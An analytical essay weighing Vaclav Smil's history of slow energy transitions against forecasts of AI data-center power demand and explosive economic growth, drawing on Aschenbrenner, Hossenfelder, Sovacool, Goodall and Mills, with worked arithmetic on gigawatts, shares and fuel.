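# Vaclav Smil's slow energy transitions as a check on AI scaling forecasts

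## How slow were past energy transitions, and why?

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian energy scholar and professor emeritus at the University of Manitoba, has reconstructed how much wood, coal, oil and gas the world has burned since 1800. His main finding is that an energy transition, a change in which energy sources dominate supply, takes two or three generations. Critics now use this finding to check AI scaling forecasts, in which the computing behind AI keeps growing fast and its demand for power grows with it. Widely cited scenarios call for about 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity in the United States by 2030 and about 100 worldwide. Smil discussed these figures in a webinar, according to the summary in Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*. If energy systems change only over decades, power on that scale should not arrive within five years, though whether this follows depends on what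 exactly Smil measured.

### Power, energy and shares

Power is the rate at which energy flows. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and one gigawatt running all year delivers 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. A plant's generating capacity is the most it can deliver at one moment. Few plants run at capacity all year, so engineers use the capacity factor, which is a plant's actual annual output as a share of what it would produce if it did. *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050* (Smil 2024) gives US capacity factors for 2022 of more than 90 percent for nuclear plants, 62 percent for natural gas, 36 percent for wind and 25 percent for solar panels. A gigawatt of solar capacity therefore yields about 2.2 TWh a year, and a gigawatt of nuclear about 8.

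Smil usually measures a transition by a source's share of primary energy, which is energy as found in nature (coal, crude oil, gas, sunlight, falling water) before anyone converts it to electricity or motion. Adding up such different sources requires a convention. A kilowatt-hour of electricity contains 3.6 megajoules, but a fuel-burning power station uses roughly 9.5 megajoules of fuel to make it, so statisticians have to decide which number to use for electricity from a dam or a wind farm. *Energy Transitions* (Smil 2020), a short paper for the Spanish foundation Funcas, gives the fossil share of world supply in 2018 under several conventions: 90.5 percent by the United Nations' preferred method, 85 percent by the oil company BP's, and about 80 percent by the International Energy Agency's, which also counts firewood and other traditional biomass. The choice of convention affects the measured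 shares of wind and solar today much more than it affects coal's share in 1880.

### The five percent clock

Smil (2010) described his method in the book *Energy Transitions*, and he gave a shorter version in the January 2014 Scientific American article *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*. He counts the years a fuel takes to go from 5 percent of world energy supply to each later milestone, up to 50 percent if it gets that far.

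| Fuel | Reached 5 percent | Years from 5 percent to later milestones | Years to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 1840 | 10%: 15; 15%: 25; 20%: 30; 25%: 35; 33%: 45; 40%: 55; 50%: 60 | 35 |
| Oil | 1915 | nearly the same intervals as coal | 40 |
| Natural gas | about 1930 | 10%: 20; 15%: 30; 20%: 40; 25%: 55; 33%: not reached by 2014 | 55 |

Wood, charcoal and crop residues supplied 85 percent of the nineteenth century's energy, although it is commonly thought of as the age of coal. Oil did not pass coal until 1964. Smil was most struck by how similar the sequences are, even though the three fuels needed quite different production methods, distribution channels and machines. He concluded from them that a new source takes 50 to 75 years to capture a large share of the world market.

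Measuring from 5 percent of world supply makes energy transitions look faster than they were, because it leaves out each fuel's early years. In a 2011 article for American Scientist, Smil dated the commercial extraction of gas from the early 1870s and counted about 60 years before it reached 5 percent. Gas then took another 55 years to reach a quarter of world supply, or about 115 years in all.

The dates are less certain than they look in the table. In the 2014 count, gas reached 25 percent around 1985. In the 2024 essay, Smil put that milestone just before the end of the century, even though he measured gas against fossil fuels alone, a smaller total that should have made the date earlier. He also moved the peak of coal's share from the 1910s to the mid-1960s. These changes don't undermine the general claim that transitions are slow, since none of the versions shows a ten-year transition,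 but they are a reason not to treat "55 years" as a fixed figure.

Wind and solar only recently passed 5 percent of world energy supply. A July 2026 commentary on the website Resilience put their share at 5.4 percent in 2024 and 5.9 percent in 2025. At half a percentage point a year, they would reach 10 percent around 2033, about ten years after passing 5 percent. Coal took fifteen years to go from 5 to 10 percent, and gas took twenty. This projection uses only two years of data, and a different accounting convention would change it, but it gives no evidence that wind and solar are growing more slowly than the older sources did.

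### Five causes

Smil's first explanation is size. In *Energy at the Crossroads*, notes for a conference in Paris, Smil (2006) pointed out that the world used fossil fuels at a rate of about 600 GW when coal was overtaking wood in the late 1890s, and at 12,000 GW by 2005. To supply half of the market today, a new source must provide some twenty times as much energy as coal did. Growth in demand makes this harder still, because the milestones are shares of a rising total, so a fuel's output can grow quickly while its share barely increases. Taken alone, the argument from size is weaker than it seems, because the economy that has to build the new supply has grown as well.

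A fuel also needs a prime mover, a machine that turns its energy into motion, before it can do much more than give heat or light. Smil wrote in the Funcas paper that without steam engines and steam turbines, the move from wood to coal would have meant only more efficient heating, and that without gas turbines, kerosene would have stayed a lamp fuel. New prime movers are rare. Steam turbines and internal combustion engines date from the 1880s and gas turbines from the 1930s, and in 2006 Smil could find no new prime mover since the Second World War.

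Distribution networks take at least as long to build as the machines. Coal needed mines and railways; oil and gas needed wells, refineries, pipelines and tankers; electricity needed high-voltage lines. Smil therefore rejects a popular comparison with mobile phones, which largely displaced landlines within two or three decades. He calls it a category mistake to compare one kind of user equipment with the whole system that keeps a civilization supplied. He cites Germany as an example of the delay. By 2019 it had built only 950 of the 7,700 kilometers of high-voltage line it needed to take in more wind and solar power. Networks cause the most delay for sources that need new machines and new routes to the customer, unlike a gas turbine next to an existing pipeline.

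Existing investment also slows transitions. In the Scientific American article, Smil valued the world's fossil fuel infrastructure at no less than $20 trillion, including the hundreds of gigawatts of coal plants that China had built in the preceding decade and expected to run for at least thirty years. He argued that owners could not afford to abandon this infrastructure even if renewable energy were free, and that "No country will walk away from such investments." This is a strong argument about replacing an old source with a new one, but it has less force when new supply is added to what exists, because a plant built for new customers does not require anyone to scrap an old one.

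The last cause, intermittency, applies only to wind and solar. Modern cities need electricity around the clock. In Germany, wind and sun could cover anything from almost none of the demand to about half of it, depending on the hour, and other plants, imports or storage must fill the gap. In Smil's 2024 example, an Asian megacity in a typhoon might need 5 to 20 GW from storage for 10 to 20 hours, or up to 400 gigawatt-hours. The largest lithium-ion installation he could cite, Moss Landing in California, held 3 gigawatt-hours. Transmission lines across a continent would help by linking places with different weather, but they are expensive and local residents often fight them.

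All five causes depend on the new source having no overwhelming advantage over the old. Smil accepts that change can be rapid when it has one. Jet engines replaced piston engines in long-distance aviation, and efficient gas furnaces replaced coal stoves, because they were cheaper or so much better that buyers did not mind the price. His case against a quick move to wind and solar therefore rests partly on their cost with storage and transmission included, and that cost can change faster than pipelines can.

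### Moore's curse

Smil thinks that people expect energy systems to improve too quickly because they are used to the pace of computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a microchip doubles every two years or less. In the 2006 notes, Smil wrote that "there is no Moore's law for energy systems", and he later called the false expectation "Moore's curse" in an *IEEE Spectrum* column of that name.

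Smil's column compares microchips with technologies that improved more slowly. He takes chip performance to double every 18 months, which he expresses as exponential growth of 46 percent a year. (That is the continuous rate; the year-on-year gain is about 59 percent.) The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5 percent a year over the twentieth century. Indoor lighting gained 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014, and the fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by 2.5 percent a year from 1973 to 2014. The energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by 1.7 percent a year. The speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6 percent a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, but has hardly changed since. Most of the gains in energy, materials and transport are between 1.5 and 3 percent a year. At 2 percent, performance takes 35 years to double.

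These figures are good evidence against expecting turbines to improve like processors, but they do not show how fast people can build more of the turbines they already have. The two rates can differ widely. By Smil's own numbers, world solar generation grew by about 29 percent a year between 2012 and 2022, and wind by 15 percent, though neither technology improved at anything like that pace. He expects such growth to become harder to sustain as the yearly additions get larger. That is reasonable, but it needs evidence other than the efficiency of steam turbines. In the column, Smil also makes an exception for solar cells, which belong to the same family of electronics as microchips and have also become cheaper.

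### What Smil concedes

Smil has been more careful than many who quote him. He wrote in 2014 that his three sequences "do not dictate the tempo of future global energy transitions". He said the next one could be hastened by safe, inexpensive nuclear power, a really cheap way to store electricity from wind and sun, or a "revolutionary policy".

Smil also grants that single countries can move faster than the world. In the United States, natural gas took 53 years to reach 5 percent of the national market and another 31 to reach 25 percent, compared with roughly 60 and 55 years worldwide. Fossil fuels overtook wood in 1875 in France, 1885 in the United States, 1965 in China and the late 1970s in India. The 2017 edition of his book follows a chapter on the universal patterns of transitions with one on national histories, and the Funcas paper ends on "different and diverging national pathways".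 The world average obscures these national differences, and it changes slowly partly because countries change at different times.

A single market can change quickly. In the 2014 article, Smil expected that "another decade or two" would pass before gas overwhelmed coal in the United States, where coal still generated more than a third of the electricity. By 2018, according to figures in Smil's 2020 paper, gas supplied 35 percent of American electricity and coal 27 percent. An eight-point lead may not count as overwhelming, but the change came sooner than he had suggested. It also involved a fuel whose turbines and pipelines already existed. Smil himself told the Paris conference that most energy forecasts are obsolete within years.

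### Two meanings of "transition"

Smil's thesis has hardened over the years, and he has changed what he means by "transition." In 2014 he counted a series of transitions, from wood to coal, from coal to oil and then to gas, with 50 to 60 years for each shift from one dominant fuel to the next. In his 2024 essay he counted only two. The first, from traditional biomass to fossil fuels, began more than two centuries ago, and he regards it as unfinished because nearly 3 billion people still depend on wood, straw and dung, mostly for cooking. The second is the present attempt to leave fossil fuels behind. He judged its progress by both the share and the amount of fossil energy. Between 1997 and 2022 the fossil share of primary energy fell from nearly 86 percent to about 82 percent, while the amount rose by almost 55 percent.

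In the webinar on AI, by the foundation's account, he went further and said that no global energy transition has ever happened, because renewables are adding to fossil fuels, not replacing them. The latest numbers fit that description. Resilience reported that fossil supply grew by 4.6 exajoules in 2025 and renewable supply by 3.2. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules, or about 278 TWh.) The longer record fits it too. A writer in New Energy World, the Energy Institute's magazine, noted that the world burned more biomass in 2023 than one or two centuries ago.

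Smil changed his test for a transition rather than contradicting himself. Coal's rise from 5 to 50 percent, which took 60 years, counts as a transition if the test is a fuel's share, but not if use of the older fuel must fall in absolute terms, because people went on burning wood in growing quantities. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* objects that every advanced economy has given up biomass as a main source of energy, with far larger populations and far higher energy use per person than when it relied on wood. The objection is correct for those countries, and Smil's own national dates support it. His claim that a transition has never happened under the stricter test of absolute decline holds only for the world as a whole.

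For the argument about AI, the change of test matters more than the dispute over the word. Rapid growth can occur alongside a low share, or without any transition at all. From 1997 to 2022 the world's yearly use of fossil fuels rose by almost 180 exajoules, although by the stricter test no transition took place in that period. The increase equals a continuous flow of about 5,700 GW of primary energy, less than half of which would remain after conversion to electricity in a typical power station.

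## How is Smil's record used against AI forecasts?

Critics dispute two kinds of forecast. The first is that AI companies will find tens or hundreds of gigawatts of power for new data centers within a few years. The second is that AI will make the whole economy grow many times faster than it does today, as some researchers expect. Critics have relied less than one would expect on Smil's estimate in Scientific American that an energy transition takes 50 to 75 years, though it seems to count against both forecasts.

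### From 10 megawatts to 100 gigawatts

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, published a detailed power forecast in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The computing used to train the largest AI models had been growing about tenfold every two years. Aschenbrenner extended that trend from the cluster, or linked set of chips, on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, counting chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

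| Year | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20 percent of US electricity production |

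The power figures all assume one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking. Aschenbrenner expected only limited efficiency gains and thought companies would use any unexpected gain to do more computing rather than to save power. In his forecast, power therefore rises tenfold whenever computing does. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 TWh, compared with total US electricity production of about 4,250 TWh.

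These figures are for the largest single cluster. Aschenbrenner expected several companies to build giant clusters, and many more chips to be used for running finished models for customers. He projected that power use for AI as a whole would rise from 1 or 2 percent of US electricity production in 2024 to 5 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2028 and 100 percent in 2030. The last figure works out to about 485 GW of continuous power, nearly five times the 100 GW of new capacity worldwide that Smil discussed in his webinar. Aschenbrenner called all these numbers rough estimates.

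He also said power was probably the biggest constraint on supply. US generation had grown by barely 5 percent in a decade, and a large new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposed using natural gas from the Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania, which was producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. By his estimate, that would run almost 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to make steam for a second turbine. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each.

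Aschenbrenner's plan requires no new fuel or prime mover. He thought turbines would be harder to obtain than gas, but still feasible. He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant would take about two years to build. He called the remaining barriers "entirely self-made": the climate commitments of governments and technology companies, slow permits, utility regulation and environmental review.

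The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder rejected this forecast in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus 2024). She agreed with Aschenbrenner that AI would soon outsmart people and begin to improve its own algorithms, but she thought that shortages of energy and data would prevent an explosion of progress. A 10 GW cluster in 2028 would need about ten power plants as well as the computers. She argued that making much more of one advanced product requires making more of every component, which means moving materials, getting plans approved and waiting for people to do their part. As an example of the delay, she cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider. Aschenbrenner expected robots to take over such work and build factories for more robots, but Hossenfelder asked where the robots would get the materials. She expected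 the robot revolution to take decades at best, and thought that only someone out of touch with the real world could expect a 100 GW cluster and a robot workforce within six years.

Hossenfelder doesn't mention Smil or the history of energy, though her argument sounds like his. The past failures she lists are predictions about AI, such as Herbert Simon's in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Simon's mistake was about what machines could do rather than how fast power plants could be built. CERN's collider is also a poor guide to gas plants, because it is a one-off machine and gas turbines are standard products. Her point about components is better, but she doesn't estimate how long the components for 100 GW would take.

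### Growth without a labor limit

The usual threshold for explosive growth comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson set it at 30 percent annual growth in the world economy, about ten times the historic rate. At that pace the economy doubles every two to three years, compared with about every 23 years at 3 percent. Davidson thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of explosive growth before 2100, but that a marked slowdown was more likely.

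Samuel Hammond, an economist, explained the reasoning and his doubts about it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). The argument starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. As long as α is below 1, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because the number of workers is limited. AI that can do every job would remove this limit, because companies could build AI workers as they build machines, and those workers would count as capital. L would then drop out, α would become 1, and the equation would become Y = A × K. Doubling the capital would double the output, and the economy could invest the extra output in more capital. If AI workers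 also improved the technology, growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

Hammond mainly objects that the result depends on very small differences in α. Growth eventually settles down if α is slightly below 1, but output accelerates toward infinity if it is slightly above. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments in 2023, found accelerating growth with α as low as 0.68, but they added a return of 0.32 from new ideas, which brings the total back to 1. Hammond expects that return to fall, citing an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. He also argues that a firm's advantages of scale do not add up to advantages for the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its revenue in making more pizza, but customers get sick of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with hamburgers.

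Energy plays almost no part in Hammond's argument, and he doesn't mention Smil. He quotes the historian Ian Morris, who said that the world lacks the resources to produce thirty times today's output by present means, but he doesn't base any argument on the quote. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent even with cheap fusion power, so scarce energy can't be his main reason for doubting it.

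### Vinding's argument from energy

The equation has no term for energy. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argued in 2022 that this omission matters, as part of a broader case that thinking is only one of many bottlenecks on growth. He observed that the world economy and world energy use have grown in very similar ways, and inferred that explosive economic growth is unlikely without explosive growth in energy production. But growth in energy production has slowed in recent decades, and world economic growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s.

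More energy requires more hardware, even if that only means more copies of existing power plants, and Vinding saw no clear reason why better software should produce that hardware. He also didn't expect much help from efficiency gains. Electric motors, pumps and transmission lines are already around 90 percent efficient, so most further growth in their output has to come from building more of them.

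At the step from software to hardware, Vinding cites, with a "cf.", a page of *Energy Innovation as a Process* (Smil 2010), an essay on lessons from liquefied natural gas, rather than the book *Energy Transitions*, published the same year. In the essay, Smil says that modern inventions require systematic research to master the theory first, then experimental design, and finally commercial use. His examples are Charles Parsons's steam turbogenerator and Rudolf Diesel's engine, and he says that gas turbines and nuclear reactors followed the same course.

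Smil's sequence of stages gives Vinding some support, because software might shorten the theoretical stage but still leave experiments to run and factories to build. However, the sequence applies to new kinds of machines, and Vinding had just granted that an energy explosion could come from building more machines of existing kinds. The claim that development happens in stages is also much weaker than the claim that energy transitions take 50 to 75 years.

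Vinding could have made a stronger case with Smil's figures for world energy use. The numbers in Smil's 2024 essay put world fossil fuel use at roughly 16,000 GW in 2022. If energy use kept pace with an economy growing at 30 percent a year, the first year would require about 4,800 GW more, not far short of the 5,700 GW that fossil fuels added in the 25 years to 2022. Even if energy use grew half as fast as the economy, the first year would require 2,400 GW more.

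The strength of this argument depends on how closely energy use must follow economic output. Vinding relies on a correlation from a period when people did nearly all the work, and AI might create far more value per unit of energy. A believer in explosive growth can also reply that AI able to do all human work would run the mines and factories too, so hardware would multiply along with software. Vinding answers that hardware production depends largely on how advanced the existing hardware is, and not on information alone. The historical record cannot settle the dispute because it contains no economy with unlimited labor.

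Vinding also argued mainly against forecasts that the economy would double within months or weeks, which are more extreme than Davidson's. Doubling every two months means growth of 6,300 percent a year. Vinding thought there was less than a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI would cause the economy to double in under a year. He noted that Davidson's 30 percent annual growth is far closer to present growth than to such rates.

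### Smil on data centers

Smil himself addressed the power forecasts in a webinar for Fundación Bankinter in February 2026. The foundation published a written account, not a transcript, so the wording and perhaps some of the errors are the foundation's. Smil compared the forecast of 50 GW in the United States by 2030 to the constant electricity use of 50 cities of a million people each. Data centers cluster near large cities, which concentrates the strain on local grids and water supplies. The United States also has no truly national grid and is slow to build new lines.

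Smil believes that energy systems change over decades, but his verdicts on AI mostly rest on other grounds. He doubts the forecasts of demand. He thinks AI's needs can be estimated one or two years ahead, but regards anything five years out as highly speculative. The forecasts are based on today's efficiency, and electronics keep improving. He also compares AI to personal computers and the internet, which he thinks changed less than their promoters had promised, and concludes that a significant fraction of the expected demand is hype, though he does not say how much. Aschenbrenner assumed instead that companies would use every gain in efficiency to do more computing, and we cannot tell from the slow pace of past energy transitions which of them is right.

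Smil dismisses data centers in space as another promise like Mars settlements and the Hyperloop. He expects ITER, the multinational fusion reactor project, to reach full operation between 2035 and 2040, and commercial fusion plants to arrive no earlier than 2045 or 2050. The 2022 ignition experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced no net energy when the whole system is counted. He would bet cautiously on nuclear fission and nothing on fusion. His doubt about fusion is hard to dispute for a 2030 deadline, and Aschenbrenner's plan does not depend on fusion.

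In arguing against small modular reactors, Smil overstates how many would be needed. Fundación Bankinter reports him as saying that 50 GW would take thousands of reactors of about 50 MW each, but it would take 1,000. "Thousands" fits only the worldwide figure of 100 GW, which would need 2,000. The usual definition of a small reactor also goes up to 300 MW, and at that size about 170 would be enough for 50 GW. Going from none to 170 by 2030 is still implausible. Smil says that no such reactor operates commercially in the West, that licensing takes years, and that few people want to live next to one. He also expects restarts of closed nuclear plants to help only marginally.

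Smil's preferred remedy is to waste less energy. By his figures, about 30 percent of the world's energy goes into food, and people throw away about 40 percent of the food, so wasted food accounts for about 12 percent of all energy use, far more than data centers need. But much of that energy is diesel, fertilizer and cooking fuel, and saving it would not deliver electricity to a particular site in the United States by 2030.

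Smil concedes the most on gas. He describes gas turbines as a mature technology that companies can order in sizes from a few megawatts to about a gigawatt and install in months. He objects that there isn't enough gas, or enough operating margin in the system, for such fast growth. Later in the same webinar, when discussing European energy security, he says that the world's oil and gas supply is ample, that a record volume of liquefied gas is available, and that anyone with money can buy energy. He names the United States among the willing sellers.

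The two statements are compatible if he meant in the first that pipelines could not bring enough gas to the places where data centers need it, but the foundation's account does not include that explanation. The objection is weak if it is about the total amount of gas. By the production figures in Situational Awareness, 50 GW of combined-cycle plants would burn about a fifth of the output of the Marcellus and Utica shale, and 50 GW of ordinary generators would burn about a third. Aschenbrenner and Smil agree that gas is the fastest option, but Smil expects the turbines to arrive quickly and the gas to run short, while Aschenbrenner considered the gas plentiful and the turbines the harder part.

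## Does a slow change of fuels mean that new power must come slowly?

Smil says companies can install gas turbines within months, so his 50 to 75 years for an energy transition must measure something other than the time it takes to add power. Energy scholars debated in 2016 how widely his figure applies, though they were thinking of renewable energy rather than data centers.

### Ten fast transitions

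In *The history and politics of energy transitions*, the energy policy scholar Benjamin Sovacool (2016) collected ten cases of energy transitions that he thought were quick. Together they affected almost a billion people.

| Place | Technology or fuel | Period | Years from 1 to 25 percent of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | efficient ballasts for office lighting | 1991–2000 | 7 |
| China | improved cookstoves | 1983–1998 | 8 |
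| Indonesia | liquefied petroleum gas stoves | 2007–2010 | 3 |
| Brazil | cars that run on gasoline or ethanol | 2004–2009 | 1 |
| United States | air conditioning | 1947–1970 | 16 |
| Kuwait | crude oil | 1946–1955 | 2 |
| Netherlands | natural gas | 1959–1971 | 10 |
| France | nuclear electricity | 1974–1982 | 11 |
| Denmark | combined heat and power | 1976–1981 | 3 |
| Ontario | coal (phase-out) | 2003–2014 | 11, from 25 percent to zero |

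Some of the rows have flaws. The French row lists a change that took eleven years, but the period it gives is only eight years long. Denmark mainly changed the fuel in its power stations between 1976 and 1981, from 90 percent oil to 95 percent coal. The Dutch case is more solid. After the discovery of the huge Groningen field, gas went from 5 percent of the country's primary energy in late 1965 to 50 percent in 1971.

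Sovacool thought both sides were partly right, Smil's included, because how long a transition takes depends on what one counts and when one starts. By Smil's count, oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market, but its share rose from 2.4 to 24 percent between 1900 and 1925.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016) that Sovacool's cases were not comparable with Smil's. Historians usually follow a transition up to 50 percent of the market, but Sovacool stopped at 25 percent. Several of his markets were small, and most adopted technologies that other countries had already spent decades developing. The Brazilian figure also counts only new cars. Flex-fuel models made up 90 percent of sales in 2009 but 40 percent of registered cars in 2010.

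However, their correction for the 25 percent threshold is too large. They double Sovacool's times, which gives 6 to 32 years excluding Brazil and Kuwait, compared with 47 to 69 years for western European economies in the twentieth century. But they also assume that market share follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) rises by the same amount every year. That quantity rises by 3.5 between 1 and 25 percent and by 4.6 between 1 and 50 percent, so reaching 50 percent takes about 1.3 times as long as reaching 25 percent, not twice. On that basis Sovacool's cases took 4 to 21 years, though the objection about small and late markets still stands.

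Smil also replied, in "Examining energy transitions" in the same journal issue. According to Grubler and colleagues, he argued that "scale matters" and that the world's fossil fuel system is too large and expensive to change fast. The economic historian Roger Fouquet took a view closer to Smil's in *Historical energy transitions* (2016). The fastest change he found within a single sector took thirty years, and changes across all sectors took much longer. Sovacool and Geels answered the critics in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions* (2016). They asked analysts to separate the different parts and scales of an energy system, and to study how falling costs and better technology speed up adoption.

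Data centers have more in common with Sovacool's fast cases than with Smil's slow ones. In Grubler and colleagues' data, a technology that uses existing infrastructure spreads in about a decade. American railways replaced steam locomotives in 12 years and Soviet railways in 13, measured from 10 to 90 percent of traffic. Upgrading existing infrastructure takes up to three decades, and building a new network takes four or five. A gas turbine next to a pipeline is like a new locomotive on old track, while a program of long-distance transmission lines belongs with the slower changes.

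They also cite studies of industrial innovations in which upfront cost and expected profit explained most of the differences in the speed of adoption within a sector. In one study, a 2.3-fold rise in profitability was enough to offset the effect of a doubling in cost. Nuclear plants and jet aircraft got through their experimental years unusually fast around the Second World War, partly because military buyers cared little about price. An AI company that expects large profits from an early start may care just as little. So the case against Sovacool, which was a warning to climate optimists, gives some reason to expect gas power for AI to grow quickly.

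### Does solar escape the old limits?

Chris Goodall, a British writer on energy, challenged Smil's figure more directly. In Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions*, he argued in 2016 that world averages make transitions look slow because coal, oil and gas reached different countries at different times. When coal reached 5 percent of world energy supply in 1840, it already provided just under 90 percent of Britain's and had little room left to grow there. The gas share of Britain's power generation rose from zero in 1991 to 38 percent ten years later. Sunshine, by contrast, is available almost everywhere at once, solar electricity can use existing wires and appliances, and panels keep getting cheaper.

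Goodall calculated that if solar kept growing by 40 percent a year, it would rise from 0.3 percent of world energy to 50 percent in about 16 years, by 2032. On that path, solar alone would have supplied about 5 percent in 2025. The Resilience commentary put wind and solar together at 5.9 percent that year, with much of it from wind. At the 29 percent annual growth Smil gives for solar from 2012 to 2022, solar would have reached about 2.5 percent by 2025 if world energy use grew by 2 percent a year.

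Growth may also be slowing. The combined share of wind and solar rose by half a percentage point in 2025, an increase of about 9 percent, although solar has been growing faster than wind. Grubler and colleagues cite a rule that new energy technologies grow by about 26 percent a year until they supply roughly 1 percent of the world's energy, and more slowly after that. Goodall was too optimistic about the rate. He also played down the new lines and storage that solar needs, as Germany's unfinished transmission network shows. Still, an eightfold rise in share within nine years is very fast, even from such a small base, and Smil's three sequences gave no reason to expect it.

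### Replacement and addition

Goodall and Smil were both arguing about shares, and a share is a poor guide to how much power people can add. A source's output O is its share s of total supply T:

O = s × T

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, at least approximately:

growth of O ≈ growth of s + growth of T

We can work through the case of coal using the dates in Smil's Scientific American article. World energy use grew by roughly 1 percent a year over the period, and the table applies that rate to every year.

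| Period | Coal's share | Growth of share, per year | Growth of total, per year | Growth of coal output, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–1855 | 5 to 10% | 4.6% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 1855–1875 | 10 to 25% | 4.6% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 1875–1900 | 25 to 50% | 2.8% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 1840–1900 | 5 to 50% | 3.8% | 1% | 4.8% |

Coal's share took sixty years to rise tenfold, but its output rose about eighteenfold in that time, doubling every 14 or 15 years. Most of that growth came from the rising share, because total energy use grew slowly. The formula also shows an error in Goodall's account of Smil. Goodall wrote that a source growing by 9 percent a year, in a world where demand grows by 3 percent, takes fifty years to go from 5 to 40 percent of the total. It would take about 37 years, and would take fifty only if the source grew by 7.4 percent a year.

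A source's output can also rise quickly while its share stays flat or falls. Sovacool notes that the United States tripled its hydroelectric capacity between 1949 and 1964, yet hydropower's share fell from 32 to 16 percent because other sources grew faster. By Goodall's figures, world coal use grew by about 2.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2012, and its share hardly moved even though this was the largest expansion of coal power in history.

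Much of that expansion took place in China. Smil calculated that China added almost 300 GW of coal plants between 2001 and 2010, at a cost of half a trillion dollars. That was more than the combined fossil fuel capacity of Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain. He used this example to show how hard the plants would be to abandon, but it is also his best example of how quickly a country can build. China averaged nearly 30 GW a year, while the American forecast he discussed in his webinar, 50 GW by 2030, comes to 10 GW a year over five years.

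A data center adds demand that any source of electricity can meet, so supplying it does not require displacing another fuel. With gas, two of Smil's five causes of delay mostly disappear, because owners need not scrap working plants and the supply does not depend on the weather. The prime mover, the gas turbine, already exists. Size and distribution remain causes of delay, since manufacturers still have to make the turbines and the sites still need to be connected. They matter more if AI companies insist on low-carbon power, or if the largest forecasts are right. China's example also proves only that a large country can add power quickly with a mature technology. In the United States, electricity generation had barely grown for a decade, and its suppliers had become used to that.

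Mark Mills, an American energy analyst, denies that any energy transition is happening and also forecasts a large AI boom. In City Journal (2026), he describes the past two decades as "continual additions to energy supplies from all sources", much as Smil did in the webinar, and expects natural gas to supply most of the electricity for data centers in the first phase of the boom. He cites Smil on the history of combustion engines but not on the speed of transitions.

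Mills's longer study for the National Center for Energy Analytics, *The Rise of AI*, estimates that AI will need 75 to 100 GW of new American generating capacity by 2030. Gas production would have to rise by 10 to 20 percent. According to the study, this is technically feasible and the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory, but new nuclear plants and transmission lines to distant wind and solar farms would take five to ten years. Smil's findings about how slowly fuels gain share, such as the forty years oil took to reach a quarter of world supply, are therefore compatible with AI getting the power it needs. Mills's forecast could still fail for lack of turbines or permits.

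### Fifty gigawatts

The 50 GW forecast is modest compared with the whole energy system. Fifty gigawatts running at full power all year would use 50 × 8.76 = 438 TWh. That is about 10 percent of US electricity production (around 4,250 TWh in Aschenbrenner's figures) and about 1.4 percent of the world's (a little over 30,000 TWh). Spread over five years, it would require US production to grow by about 2 percent a year. Actual use would be lower, because data centers do not run at full power all the time. NCEA equates 75 GW with about 550 TWh a year, or 84 percent of the maximum, and at that rate 50 GW would use about 370 TWh.

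Fuel is an even smaller obstacle. A power station that turns 38 percent of its fuel into electricity uses about 9.5 megajoules of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so generating the 438 TWh forecast for the United States in 2030 would take about 4.2 exajoules. That is less than one year's ordinary growth in world fossil fuel supply, which rose by 4.6 exajoules in 2025, according to Resilience. The extra fuel would shift the world shares that Smil tracks by less than one percentage point. But a world total doesn't show whether a particular county in Virginia has a pipeline or a substation with spare capacity.

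Aschenbrenner's larger projection for 2030 has AI using as much electricity as the whole United States produced in 2024. By the same arithmetic, generating it would take about 40 exajoules of fuel, or nearly nine years of that growth. Smil's point about scale is a serious objection to forecasts this large, even though they don't require one fuel to replace another.

### Thirty percent a year

Explosive growth is a claim about T, the total, so the history of total energy use is more relevant here than Smil's milestones. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would double in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 = 2.6 years and rise tenfold in 8.8. The fastest doubling on record took about 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, or roughly 4 percent a year. Fossil fuel use has risen twentyfold since the 1890s, which took more than a century. At 30 percent a year, the same rise would take 11.4 years.

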